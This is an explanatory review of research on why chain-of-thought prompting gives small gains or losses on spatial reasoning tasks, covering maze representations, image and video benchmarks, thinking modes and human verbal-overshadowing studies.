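# Why chain-of-thought prompting breaks down on spatial reasoning tasks: the competing explanations and the evidence

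## What chain-of-thought prompting is, and what counts as failure on a spatial task

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks a language model to write out its reasoning steps in words before it answers. This greatly improves accuracy on mathematics and logic problems. On spatial problems, such as finding a way through a maze or working out which of two objects is nearer, it often adds little, and on some tests it lowers the score. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference. Judging between them is easier with some background on how a language model produces text, what the written steps contribute, and what comparison a researcher is making when reporting that CoT fails.

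### How written steps help

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, chunks that are often a word or a piece of a word. It takes in a sequence and outputs one more token. (Strictly, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one.) The software adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, over and over, until the answer ends. If $f$ stands for the model, $x$ for the question and the dot for joining two strings, the text grows like this:

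$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x)\cdot f\big(f^{k}(x)\big)$$

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines chain of thought as a process in which the model outputs intermediate tokens and receives them back as input before it answers. The model can therefore use each written step when it generates the next.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved examples before the real question and included the working in each example, where the usual prompt gives only the answer. One example asks how many tennis balls a man has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The usual prompt answers 11, and theirs first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria has if it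 starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the example without working. After the example with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of similar word problems, worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) later found that telling a model to think step by step, without any examples, works about as well.

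Two controls in the original experiments show that the content of the reasoning steps matters, as does their position before the answer. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, scores stayed at the baseline. Scores also stayed there when the reasoning came after the answer. The same experiments showed the first limits of the method. The gain was tiny or negative on single-step problems, and small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they gave only the answer.

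There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gain. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, use the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. A model that has to answer at once gets one pass through those layers. If it writes two hundred tokens first, it gets two hundred more passes, and each can use what the earlier ones wrote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares a written token to a recurrent state, a stored result that the next stage of a computation picks up. It proves that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer without intermediate steps cannot solve the general problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. For networks with one-way links, it shows that a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's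 length is still too few, but a number that grows with the square of that length is enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains a similar proof for problems whose steps have to run one after another.

Whether a maze has a route from start to goal is a question about whether two points are connected. In theory, CoT should help with this kind of problem, so weak results on mazes are puzzling. But the proofs concern inputs that grow without bound, and they show only that some setting of a network's weights would work. They don't establish whether training finds that setting, or how a real model handles a maze five cells wide.

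### Kinds of spatial task

The tests fall into three families. Navigation tasks require the model to find a route through a maze or across a map, or to work out where written directions end up. Layout tasks require it to produce an arrangement, such as tiles that cover a floor, furniture that fits a room, or a map of rooms that matches a description. In the layout task of *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), the model answers a question about the relative positions of named items, then draws them in a grid of typed characters, with left-right neighbours in the same row and above-below neighbours in the same column.

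Tasks on spatial relations ask which thing is left of, nearer than or behind another. The answer can depend on the point of view, since what is on the camera's left may be on the right of a person facing the camera. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, sort thirteen sets of such questions into two groups. One covers two-dimensional relations within a single picture, usually from the camera's viewpoint. The other covers depth, movement and matching across several pictures, often from the viewpoint of an object in the scene. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, make finer distinctions, separating qualitative relations ("inside", "next to") from measured ones, and fixed scenes from those the solver must mentally transform by turning an object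 or moving the viewpoint.

A task from any family can be presented as text, images or video. Images and video require a multimodal model, a language model that also takes them as input, and such a model can also fail by misreading the picture before any reasoning starts. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used only text mazes in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* so that they could vary the format without also testing vision. The distinction between text and image tasks is less clear in practice. Multimodal models tested in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) received a picture of a maze, transcribed it into a grid of tokens and then listed paths in words, so after the first few lines of output they were working on a text maze.

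### One maze in two formats

A small maze shows what the choice of format involves. It has 3×3 cells, written (row, column) and counted from (0,0) at the top left. The start is (0,0) and the goal is (2,2). An adjacency list gives the maze as the pairs of cells that a passage connects:

```
(0,0)-(0,1)   (0,1)-(0,2)   (0,1)-(1,1)   (1,1)-(2,1)
(2,1)-(2,2)   (0,0)-(1,0)   (1,0)-(2,0)   (0,2)-(1,2)
start (0,0)   goal (2,2)
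```

A character grid draws the same maze with text symbols, one row per line, where `#` is wall and `.` is open:

```
S....
.#.#.
.#.#.
.#.##
.#..G
```

The nine cells are in the first, third and fifth rows and columns of the drawing. The character between two adjacent cells shows whether a passage joins them or a wall separates them.

The solution is right, down, down, right, which passes through (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1). The cell (1,2) is directly above the goal, but a wall separates them. The path right, right, down, down also takes four moves and heads steadily towards the goal, but its last move goes through that wall. The most common error that Li and colleagues saw was of this type, where the path headed straight for the goal and ignored the walls.

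A written solution from the list might begin "from (0,0) passages lead to (0,1) and (1,0); from (0,1) they lead on to (0,2) and (1,1)". Each sentence records how far the search has got, and the next one can start from there. If the model wrongly writes that (1,2) opens onto the goal, the next sentence can start from that error too, because the claim is now part of the model's input.

The character grid reaches a language model as one string of 29 characters, counting the four line breaks. If we number them from 0, the character in row $r$ and column $c$ of the drawing is number $6r + c$, so horizontal neighbours are 1 character apart and vertical neighbours are 6 apart. The cell (1,2) is character 16, the wall beneath it is character 22 and the goal is character 28. Nothing in the string marks 16 and 22 as touching, so a reader has to know the width of the drawing and count. The width also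 changes from maze to maze. In this style of drawing, vertical neighbours are 10 characters apart in a maze five cells wide and 18 apart in one nine cells wide.

Transformers in general seem to have trouble looking up a character at a distance that varies. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of zeros and ones, and all three failed on a substantial fraction of them. The paper attributes the failure to how transformers encode position, which suits a lookup at a fixed distance better than one whose distance depends on input length. The task was copying, so applying the result to mazes is an inference, though a natural one.

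Tokens add a further difficulty because they may not line up with characters. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, point out that the tokenizer may put several squares of a text map into one token, which makes it hard for the model to locate rows and columns. In the letter grids of *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), letters separated by spaces became separate tokens, while unspaced letters merged into small groups. Merging made accuracy fall much more steeply on word searches, but the unspaced grids did better on another task in the same set. Li and colleagues number their rows and put each character in quotation marks, which should keep the squares apart but makes the string longer.

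The list and the grid can hold the same information about a maze, but they differ greatly in how easy they are to reason from. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts a maze between list, typed diagram and image in either direction, and that produced the mazes of Li and colleagues. The standard account of the difference is much older than language models. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in each from the other, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. According to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), the idea grew out of a dispute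 among psychologists in the 1970s over whether the mind holds image-like representations.

What is "quick and easy" depends on the reader. For Larkin and Simon, the effort an inference takes depends jointly on the data, the operations the reader can perform on them, and how the reader's attention moves. Physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams find them largely useless. Larkin and Simon also distinguish sentential data, which form a single sequence, from diagrammatic data, which a reader can look up by location in a plane.

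By that definition, the character grid is a diagram on paper, where a reader can look at the square above G and see a wall, but a sequence when it is fed to a language model as a string. The string is awkward to use because information about up and down is scattered through it at intervals. The adjacency list is also a sequence, but each entry states a whole connection and names both ends. To learn from the list that (1,2) has no passage to (2,2), a reader must check all eight entries, whereas the grid has a `#` at that spot. Finding a route, however, mostly requires knowing which connections exist.

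Researchers now use this distinction to design tests. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a benchmark that presents the same network problem as a matrix of numbers and as a drawing, so that a difference in score reflects the representation and not the problem. The choice of text also matters. Another task in the benchmark shows a mathematical function as a graph or as text, and the text is a formula rather than program code. If it were code, a higher score on the text version might reflect an advantage of code over prose rather than of text over images.

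### Three meanings of "breaks down"

When a researcher reports that CoT breaks down on spatial tasks, the claim may rest on any of three comparisons.

The strongest claim is that CoT scores below direct answering, in which the model gives its answer with no written reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues report an average loss of 3% on questions about images. Direct answering takes care to set up, because many recent models write out steps by default. Sprague and colleagues tell the model to generate the answer immediately, and they check that the answer comes early in the output. Kancheti and colleagues only tell the model to solve the question, without asking it to think first, so their models may still write some reasoning.

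A weaker claim is that CoT helps on spatial tasks, but less than it does in mathematics. Sprague and colleagues gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. A spatial task's category depends on how it is posed. For example, a maze given as a list amounts to a shortest-path problem on a graph, which they classify as symbolic.

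The remaining claim is a format gap, meaning that CoT scores lower than the same model does with another format. The difference may be in how the problem is presented, as when a maze is given as a list instead of a grid, or in how the model reasons. When *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) presented the task of counting paths in a graph as text, step-by-step prose scored 38 and writing a program scored 98. Sprague and colleagues likewise found that a model does better when it only sets up a formal problem and outside software solves it.

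Most disputes about CoT and spatial reasoning mix these claims up, and a result from Li and colleagues shows how much they can differ. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 34% of 5×5 mazes presented as character grids, both when answering directly and with CoT, but it solved 86% with CoT when the same mazes were presented as adjacency lists. CoT made no difference to accuracy on the grids, while changing the format raised accuracy with CoT by 52 points. The experiment proves neither that written reasoning harms spatial performance nor that mazes are easy for the model.

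The three claims also call for different explanations. A loss means that the written steps hurt performance, perhaps by drawing the model away from what the picture shows. A small gain requires only that the steps contribute little. A format gap suggests that the model can do the reasoning but has trouble converting the input into a format it can use.

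## Measured effects of step-by-step prompting on spatial tasks

Most of the measurements compare CoT with direct answering, and most use pictures or video. The largest comparison, by Kancheti and colleagues, covers seventeen models in the preprint posted in April 2026 and twenty-one in the version published in July. Both versions use the same thirteen sets of multiple-choice questions about images. CoT lowered the scores of most of the open models by a few points and made almost no difference to OpenAI's GPT models.

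### Thirteen image benchmarks, two prompts

The direct prompt describes the model as a spatial-reasoning assistant that solves the user's question. The CoT prompt adds an instruction to write the thinking process between one pair of tags and the final answer between another. Both prompts use the same question and answer options. A second language model reads each reply and matches it to an option. To check this judge, Kancheti and colleagues re-scored one model's replies with GPT-4o, and the two judges agreed almost perfectly.

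These are the average scores over the thirteen benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 | −2.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07 | 65.43 | −0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81 | 42.23 | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33 | 37.18 | −1.15 |
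| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.55 | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40 | 67.79 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65 | 69.00 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.86 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86 | 60.63 | −1.23 |

The first eight models are open, and CoT lowered all their scores. The paper reports an average loss of 3%, which is correct for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the eight open models lost 2.3 points on average.

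Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, did worse with chain-of-thought prompting on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks. Its biggest drop, from 83.78 to 76.09, came on the half of CV-Bench that covers depth and relative distance. It gained 1.7 points on 3DSRBench, which tests the position and orientation of objects in three dimensions. The published average weights each benchmark equally, although they range from 150 questions to about 5,200 in 3DSRBench. Weighting each question equally would shrink the average loss from 3.0 points to about 1.8.

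### How much of this is noise

Kancheti and colleagues ran the open models three times with different random seeds, and the scores on a single benchmark rarely moved by more than one point. That measures how much the model's output varies between runs. It leaves out the luck of which questions happen to be in the benchmark, which is usually the larger source of error. For an average over thirteen equally weighted benchmarks, the standard error from this source is

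$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{13}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{13}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of correct answers on benchmark $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of questions. With the scores and sizes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this comes to about 0.6 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most about 0.8, and probably less, because both prompts use the same questions. As a rough rule, then, a change smaller than about 1.7 points could easily be chance.

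By that rule, the losses of the three Qwen2.5-VL models, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B are real, while the changes for the other three open models and all five GPT models are within noise. Three of the GPT models gained slightly and two lost slightly, as one would expect if CoT had no effect on them.

Some of the real losses may come from replies that never reach a usable answer. The judge is told to reject a long reply that makes no explicit choice, so a chain that rambles or runs out of space without choosing counts as wrong. InternVL3.5-38B lost more than any other open model, and over half of its loss comes from MindCube and MMSIBench, two benchmarks with several images per question. On MMSIBench it fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets about 26% on those questions even with the images blanked out, so 12.7% looks more like missing answers than bad spatial judgement.

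The wording of the CoT prompt matters too. For models that their developers had trained to reason, Kancheti and colleagues used each model's own training prompt. When they gave GThinker, one of these models, the generic CoT prompt instead, it dropped from 62.52 to 59.57, and another, Vision-G1, dropped from 63.26 to 62.06. Those shifts are about as big as the effect of CoT itself. Six of the eight reasoning models they tested this way scored higher with the direct prompt, mostly by less than 1.5 points. GThinker went the other way and fell by 23 points without its usual prompt, because it often produced blank lines until it hit the length limit. (How such models compare with the models they grew out of is a separate question, which bears on training.)

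Kancheti's direct prompt also leaves models free to reason. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) tests the two smaller Qwen2.5-VL models with a direct prompt that asks for the option letter alone and a CoT prompt that asks the model to think step by step first. CoT again clearly lowered performance for both models, on benchmarks covering images, 3D scenes and video. So the loss on this model family doesn't depend on using a direct prompt that lets models reason.

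The GPT results need more caution. GPT-5 models write hidden reasoning before they reply unless the caller reduces it, and the paper describes no such setting. The two conditions for GPT-5 therefore probably differ only in whether the model writes extra visible reasoning. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano also sometimes declined to answer under CoT on two benchmarks, and their CoT scores there count only the questions they answered. Leaving out those two benchmarks roughly doubles GPT-5's loss from CoT, to about 1.3 points. About half of that loss comes from MindCube, where a model has to combine views of one scene from several positions. GPT-5 fell from 42.8% to 35.7% on MindCube with CoT, and ten of the thirteen models in the table above also did worse on it with CoT.

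### Which questions gain and which lose

If CoT helps with some types of spatial question and hurts with others, an average could hide both effects. Three studies break the results down by question type, and their findings don't agree very well.

For *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 questions about cluttered real photographs. The questions fall into six categories, and each has a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. To test CoT, they gave 150 of the questions, 25 per category, to InternVL3-78B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that CoT reliably helps only with orientation, meaning which way things face or turn.

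The results support that only weakly. With CoT, InternVL3-78B went from 60% to 64% on multiple-choice orientation questions and from 24% to 28% on open-ended ones, which is one extra correct answer out of 25 each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 56% to 24% on the multiple-choice version. It rose from 0% to 32% on the open-ended version, but the 0% is suspicious because the same model, answering directly, got 31.7% on all 202 orientation questions in the full benchmark, about the same as its CoT score. The overall direct score in the CoT comparison, 38.24%, isn't possible with 150 questions. It matches 13 correct out of 34, so the direct run seems to have covered far fewer questions than the CoT run.

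The clearest result in the test is that Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiple-choice score fell from 54.67% to 36.67% with CoT, a loss of 27 questions out of 150, which is too many for chance. In three of the six categories, its score with CoT was close to the 25% that guessing would give. However, when Wasi and colleagues had the model review its own reasoning and answer again, it scored 57.33%, slightly above its score without CoT. Rereading its own text would be unlikely to restore a lost ability to judge these scenes, so at least part of the drop probably comes from how the first replies ended. InternVL3-78B lost four questions out of 150 on multiple choice and one on the open-ended version, both well within noise.

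Chunhachatrachai, Faure and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIOROUTE*, used a larger test, the 3,519 questions of SQA3D. Each one asks about an indoor scene that the model sees as video. They compared a short direct prompt with a two-round form of CoT, where the model reasons, thinks again and then commits to an answer. Overall accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
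| Qwen2-VL-2B | 42.0 | 38.9 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.3 | 42.1 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.8 | 38.5 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.3 | 47.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.3 | 28.2 | +4.9 |

With this many questions, a change of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and only the Qwen3 change is smaller than that. Chunhachatrachai and colleagues sort the questions by first word, and the losses are concentrated in two groups. "Can" questions ask whether an action is possible from where the observer stands, and nearly all have a yes-or-no answer. Qwen2-VL-2B lost 20 points on these. "How" questions are nearly all "how many", and Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost 19 points on them. "Which" questions are mostly about direction. Changes on these ranged from −5.4 to +3.4 points across the five models, and three of the five were losses, so they don't clearly show the benefit that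 Wasi and colleagues report for orientation.

The scoring explains some of this. Software extracts the answer from each reply and counts it as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, which penalises a model that doesn't answer a yes-or-no question plainly. This may also explain why Llama gained. Answering directly, Llama got only 18% of the "Can" questions right, much worse than a coin flip, so many of its direct replies were probably not a plain yes or no. A prompt that got it to state a clear answer would raise its score without improving its spatial reasoning. The researchers also omitted SQA3D's description of where the observer is standing and facing from both the direct and CoT conditions, so a model asked which way to turn was partly guessing under either prompt.

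The third study, *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), tests skills a robot would need. It splits everyday tasks such as rinsing a cup into fourteen skills, including pointing at an object, drawing a box around it, predicting the path of a hand, planning a route and choosing the next action. The study tested twenty models on 4,469 questions, using both prompts with every model. The effect of CoT varied by model and skill. Most gains were negligible, typically under 10%, and some models got worse. GPT-5 had the best overall score at 52%, against 89% for people, so CoT had plenty of room to help. Giving models more computation when answering also did little.

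These studies suggest that small open models often do worse with CoT on questions that need a short answer, such as a count or a yes or no, though part of that loss comes from how researchers score the replies. CoT's advantage on orientation questions in SpatiaLab doesn't hold in the larger test.

### VSI-Bench, the early result on video

The result that later papers cite most often is older. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, built VSI-Bench, with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Some have a choice of answers, such as which of several objects is closest to the door. Others ask for a number, such as the area of a room, and these need a score that gives credit for being close. If $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the model's estimate, the score is

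$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right)$$

Each value of $\theta$ sets an error tolerance, from under 50% down to under 5%, and the score is the share of the ten tolerances that the estimate meets. If a room is 25 square metres, an estimate of 28 square metres is off by 12%, which meets eight tolerances and scores 0.8.

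Yang and colleagues tried three prompting methods on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in their tests. The first added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The second, self-consistency, ran that prompt five times with some randomness and took the most common answer. The third, tree-of-thoughts, had the model draft several plans, choose one, produce three candidate answers and pick the one it was most confident in. Compared with no special prompting, step-by-step prompting and tree-of-thoughts each lowered the average score by about 4%, and self-consistency lowered it by 1.1%. The largest losses, 8% to 21%, were in estimating room size and object size. Scores improved on estimating absolute distance and on identifying the order in which objects appear in the video.

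It isn't clear whether the 4% loss is in percentage points. The chart's caption describes the changes as relative to the baseline, which was only about 45%, so a relative loss of 4% would be less than two percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also ran the prompt on 500 questions from VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, to show that it works on other material. The paper's text gives a gain of 1.6%, but its table shows a rise from 77.2 to 79.8, which is 2.6 points. Even the larger figure is only 13 questions, so it's weak evidence that CoT helps on general video. The losses on size estimates are much harder to dismiss, although they come from one model that is now several generations old.

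### Newer models with thinking switched on and off

Developers train many newer models to write long reasoning by default before replying, and usually offer a setting that turns this "thinking mode" down or off. Researchers can now compare a single model's answers to identical questions with thinking on and off. This differs from adding a CoT prompt because developers have trained the model extensively to reason in thinking mode, and the model may still write out some steps in its visible reply when the mode is off.

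The settings also mean different things in different models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), a study with no spatial questions, notes that the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still leaves some reasoning on, while OpenAI's "none" setting disables it. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question in that study and Qwen3.5-397B averaged 2,639. If a benefit appears in one model and not another, the difference may partly reflect how much each reasoned.

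Thinking produces only small gains on questions about video. In *ViSTR-Bench* (2026), a test of motion and position in moving scenes, thinking raised GPT-5.4 from 56.1% to 62.0% and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro from 56.8% to 60.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6 slipped from 55.4% to 54.7%. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) separates questions about what the camera currently shows from questions that require combining different parts of a video. Across nine models, thinking lowered accuracy on current-view questions by an average of 1.0 point, and six models got worse. If thinking had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. On questions that require combining parts of a video, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and helped eight of the nine models, a split that would occur by chance only about one time in twenty-five.

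That result seems to conflict with MindCube, where a CoT prompt hurt most models on questions that also require combining several views. The two tests differ in the models, the questions and the kind of reasoning, and any of these could explain the conflict. Trained reasoning may be good at keeping track of several views, while a CoT prompt alone may not get a model to do this.

Some tests show much bigger gains. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 52.0% to 64.4%, while two small Gemma 4 models gained about 3 and 5 points. Without thinking, the models scored barely above chance, and one of the Gemma models got exactly the scores it would get by giving the same answer to every two-option question.

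*PlanarBench* (2026) is a text-based task in which the model has to draw a network of points and links that can be laid out flat with no links crossing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 39.5 of 199 problems without thinking and 95.5 with it, and Kimi K2 went from 25 to 78. GPT-5 solved 124.5 on its normal setting and 124.0 on its "high" reasoning setting, but both settings include reasoning, so this compares only two amounts of it.

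The largest gain comes from *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), which has 1,400 visual reasoning problems, many of them not strictly spatial. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 28.27 with reasoning disabled and 69.80 on its default setting. According to the usage records, it wrote no reasoning tokens in the first condition, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons available. The result for GPT-5 in Kancheti's study could change by a similar amount if the direct condition really switched reasoning off.

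The gain seems to grow with the number of steps a problem takes. Thinking helps a lot with drawing a network, which takes many choices that depend on one another. It helps a little when the answer requires combining frames, and hardly at all when the answer is visible in the current view. This fits the idea that written steps store intermediate results. However, no study varies the number of steps while keeping the model and the type of input fixed, so for now the pattern comes from comparing different tests.

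### The effects side by side

The table below assigns each result to one of the three meanings of failure: a loss, a gain that is small compared with the gain in mathematics, or a format gap. "Within noise" means there were too few questions to rule out chance. The maze result from Li and colleagues is included as the clearest case of a format gap. Changes are in percentage points, except where the unit in the VSI-Bench paper is unclear.

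| Task type | Input | Models | Effect of written reasoning | Size | Meaning of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed spatial relations (Kancheti and colleagues) | Images | Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-OneVision | −2.6 to −4.5 | Beyond noise, modest | Loss |
| The same | Images | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | −1.2 to +0.5 | Within noise | Small gain |
| Real photographs, multiple choice (Wasi and colleagues) | Images | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −18.0 | Large, but reversed by a second pass | Loss |
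| The same | Images | InternVL3-78B | −2.7 | Within noise | Small gain |
| Questions about a room (Chunhachatrachai and colleagues) | Video | Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL | −3.1 to −6.3 | Beyond noise; up to −20 on yes-or-no questions | Loss |
| The same | Video | Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.6 | Within noise | Small gain |
| The same | Video | Llama 3.2 Vision | +4.9 | Beyond noise, perhaps due to answer format | Small gain |
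| Robot skills (Qi and colleagues) | Images and video | Twenty models up to GPT-5 | Mixed, mostly under 10 | Mostly negligible | Small gain |
| Room and object sizes (Yang and colleagues) | Video | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −8% to −21% | Large | Loss |
| Moving scenes (*ViSTR-Bench*) | Video | GPT-5.4, Seed-2.0-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.7 to +5.9 | Modest | Small gain |
| Current view (*OVO-S-Bench*) | Video | Nine models with a thinking mode | −1.0 | Within noise | Small gain |
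| Several frames combined (*OVO-S-Bench*) | Video | The same nine | +3.9 | Probably real, modest | Small gain |
| 3D reasoning (*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*) | Images | Qwen3.5-35B | +12.4 | Large | None |
| Drawing a network (*PlanarBench*) | Text | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Kimi K2 | +28 and +27 | Large | None |
| Visual puzzles, partly spatial (*Game2Real-Bench*) | Images | GPT-5.6-Sol | +41.5 | Large | None |
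| 5×5 mazes (Li and colleagues) | Text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 on character grids; +52 from switching to adjacency lists | Large between formats | Format gap |

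## The view that words are a poor medium for spatial thinking

Perhaps the simplest explanation for weak results on spatial tasks is that written language is poorly suited to them. A layout has two or three dimensions, while a sentence has one. Larkin and Simon used this difference to explain why diagrams can be easier to work with than text. A model that reasons only in words has to turn every arrangement into a string before reasoning about it. Proponents of this view expect better prompts to help only a little, and they think the remedy is a model that also reasons in pictures.

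Text can represent a grid exactly, so the claim that words are a poor medium for spatial thinking has to be about how well words work in practice, or about things that don't divide neatly into cells, such as faces and photographs.

### Words and images in human thinking

Much of the support comes from psychology. Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory holds that people process information in two systems, one for language and one for images. Paivio argued that people remember pictures better than words because they tend to store a picture in both systems, as an image and as a name. Alan Baddeley's model similarly divides working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. One part, the phonological loop, holds speech, and another, the visuospatial sketchpad, holds what things look like and where they are. Something we see can enter the loop only if we put it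 into words, and repeating a nonsense sound aloud blocks that conversion. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites both theories as reasons to build a model that draws while it reasons.

Putting something into words can also impair memory of it. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery, had half of them describe the robber, and then asked everyone to find the robber among eight photographs. People who had written a description did 25% worse than people who had spent the time listing US states and their capitals. According to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, people in such experiments usually err by picking a wrong face rather than by saying that the right one is missing.

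The effect, called verbal overshadowing, is real but probably smaller than it first seemed. For *Registered Replication Report* (2014), many laboratories repeated the experiment under a plan fixed in advance. People who described the robber right after the video were 4% less likely to identify the robber, and people who waited 20 minutes before describing were 16% less likely. Meissner and Brigham's 2001 meta-analysis, cited in *Why Do Words Hurt*, also found a small effect. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* points out that describing a face sometimes even helps.

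*How Did You Get Here from There?* (Fiore and Schooler, 2002) tested verbal overshadowing with a map, which makes it more relevant here than the experiments with faces. In the experiment, 81 students studied a map of a small town with a marked route and 16 landmarks. About half then wrote down everything they remembered about the route, while the others wrote about a time their memory had failed them. Everyone then estimated distances between pairs of landmarks, some in a straight line and some along the route. Fiore and Schooler chose pairs for which the two distances were almost unrelated, so a person who knew only the route couldn't use it to guess the straight-line distance.

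Fiore and Schooler measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's estimates and the true distances. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.41 among people who had described the route and 0.52 among those who hadn't. Describing the route made no overall difference to accuracy for distances along it. Fiore and Schooler argue that people can put a sequence of turns into words with little loss, but that a word such as "northwest" is too vague to convey angles and distances. A model that solves a maze by writing "right, down, down, right" might similarly record its moves well but represent the overall shape poorly.

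There are two reasons to be cautious about that analogy. The students described the route because they were told to, so we don't know whether describing the whole layout would also have hurt their performance. These are also all memory experiments. The face or map was gone by the time people started writing, whereas a multimodal model still has the picture in its input while it writes, so its words may mislead it but can't replace a fading memory.

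### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested the analogy on models. They took six tasks on which psychologists had found that deliberating makes people worse, created hundreds or thousands of examples for most of the tasks, and ran models from 2024 on them with and without CoT. They reasoned that models probably share the human limits that come from language itself, but not those that come from other sources, such as a small working memory.

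CoT caused large losses on three of the tasks, including face recognition, in which the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces in a problem had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description in those terms would fit every candidate equally well. All six models did worse with CoT, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%.

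In the second task, the model read 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. CoT lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing gives 50%. In one example from the paper, it wrongly wrote that all the strings had seven letters, then rejected a valid string because it had six. The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles. One obvious feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every label right. With CoT it needed 12.5 and often failed to finish within the limit of 15.

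Only the face task is evidence about pictures, because the other two had no images for words to distort. In those two, CoT hurt performance because the model wrote down a plausible rule and then relied on it. When Liu, Geng and colleagues explicitly told the models to match licence plates, CoT did as well as direct answering, so reasoning in words wasn't the problem in that task.

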